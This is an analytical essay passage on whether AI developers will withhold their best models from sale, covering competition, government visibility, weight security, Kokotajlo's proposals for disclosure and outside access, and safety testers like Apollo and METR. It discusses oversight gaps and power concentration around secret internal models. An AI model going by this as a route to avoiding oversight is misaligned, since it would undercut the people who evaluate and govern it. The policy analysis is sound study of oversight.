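Running other businesses takes skills that AI companies mostly lack. A bank, for example, buys software from a supplier that understands its regulations and will help when something breaks. A developer can hire experts in banking, insurance and farming, but it has to manage them all and accept legal responsibility for what they sell. If it sells the model instead, thousands of companies can find uses for it at their own expense. A sufficiently capable model might run these businesses itself, which would make the developer's lack of skills matter less, but it would still need permits, factories and customers' trust.

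Competition is the hardest obstacle to keeping models for internal use. In a simple example, several developers have equally good models, and each must spend $10 million before it can sell access. A single seller would take in $100 million and make a $90 million profit. If two or more sell, they force the price down to the cost of serving customers, and each loses its $10 million. The developers might all be better off if nobody sold than if everybody did. But when nobody is selling, any one of them can gain $90 million by starting, so they would not all keep holding back without an agreement that competition law would probably forbid. Real models differ enough that several companies can sell at a profit, which makes a general refusal to sell even less likely.

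A developer with a long lead faces less of this pressure, because customers can't get a better model elsewhere. It could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for research, as AI 2027's fictional company does. This reasoning contradicts Kantrowitz's account, in which such a developer sells its best model, and which leaves out the option of selling the second-best.

*Model access for third-parties* gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. OpenAI's later releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra make that estimate look too high. The post also gave more than a 50% chance that companies will not put superhuman AI researchers on general sale before reaching superintelligence, and those releases are not evidence against that forecast. When a reader asked how companies could keep growing without selling better models, the reply listed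 wider use of existing models, private demonstrations for investors, government money and other lines of business.

Sam Altman has rejected the idea of keeping the best models for internal use. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Kantrowitz quotes, and he called the concentration of power with AI "terrifying". Keeping this promise requires no sacrifice from him as long as selling the models is also the profitable choice.

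### What the state cannot see

If a company kept its best model for its own use, the government might not know about it. Officials' main interventions in 2026, over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, came around the time of releases, and the June executive order ties its review to the day that trusted partners receive a model. A developer that never offers a model to outsiders gives officials no such occasion to step in. The NSA knew about the code-breaking discoveries because the companies had reported them.

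AI Frontiers describes policymakers as "flying blind", unable to track what internal models can do or check how well companies protect them. The second problem could be more urgent. Public models are already months old, so a foreign government that wants the best American model has to steal an internal one, and the US government can't help guard a model it doesn't know exists. The think tank RAND ranks protection for AI weights from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. In 2025 Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 met level 2.

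Secrecy complicates the forecast of a government takeover, because a state can't seize or share a capability it doesn't know about. But Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House out of self-interest. If they don't and an employee reveals the project, the president may shut it down, but if they have already explained why the work must stay secret, the president is more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. If the leaders do tell the White House, a few executives and officials would know about the model, while Congress, the courts and the public would not.

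He thinks this would be dangerous even with good intentions. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to judge whether a system smarter than themselves was trustworthy, without help from the outside experts most likely to find a mistake. If the system worked as intended, the same small group would have enormous power over everyone else.

### Disclosure and outside access

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness about AGI would make things worse by encouraging rivals to race. He changed his mind because he thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will probably find out anyway. He would keep the weights secret but make companies publish what their best internal models can do once those models reach certain scores. They would also have to publish their arguments that the models are safe, let employees criticise those arguments in public, and give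 at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally.

Publishing test scores would help competitors a little by showing them what is possible and perhaps which line of research to fund. Publishing a specific discovery, such as a way to break a cipher, would help them much more than publishing a general measure of programming skill. Disclosure rules could have developers publish scores but share dangerous findings only with a few cleared experts.

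Access for outside researchers would have a benefit besides scrutiny. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside organisations working on AI safety, cyber defence or better public decisions will fall behind unless they can use the same models as the companies' staff. It suggests that equal access could be worth more to these organisations than having ten times as many people. They can't buy that access if a developer doesn't sell its best model.

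Safety testers may also lack the access they need to a model that is on sale. A commenter on the post said that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to a version of Fable without the filters that block some AI research. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, another testing organisation, a version without such filters.

The main objection to wider access is that each additional user might leak the model's secrets or have a password stolen by a spy. One reply to the post is that companies will have to protect their models against their own employees anyway, because some may be careless or disloyal. If those protections work against thousands of employees, adding one outsider for every five of them shouldn't raise the risk much.

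Outside access also depends on the companies' goodwill. Some contributors thought evaluators might do better to keep quiet about any special access, so that companies would not face requests from everyone else. Others objected that evaluators could then no longer complain publicly when a company refused them. An evaluator in that position is a poor substitute for official oversight, because the government may never hear about the refusal.

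AI Frontiers proposes that the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models earlier in development, long before a company decides whether to sell them. The period before release could then serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to repair software. Earlier testing would let officials see models that developers never meant to release. It would also show them which capabilities might be worth keeping for the state, which could make the government more inclined to withhold models itself.
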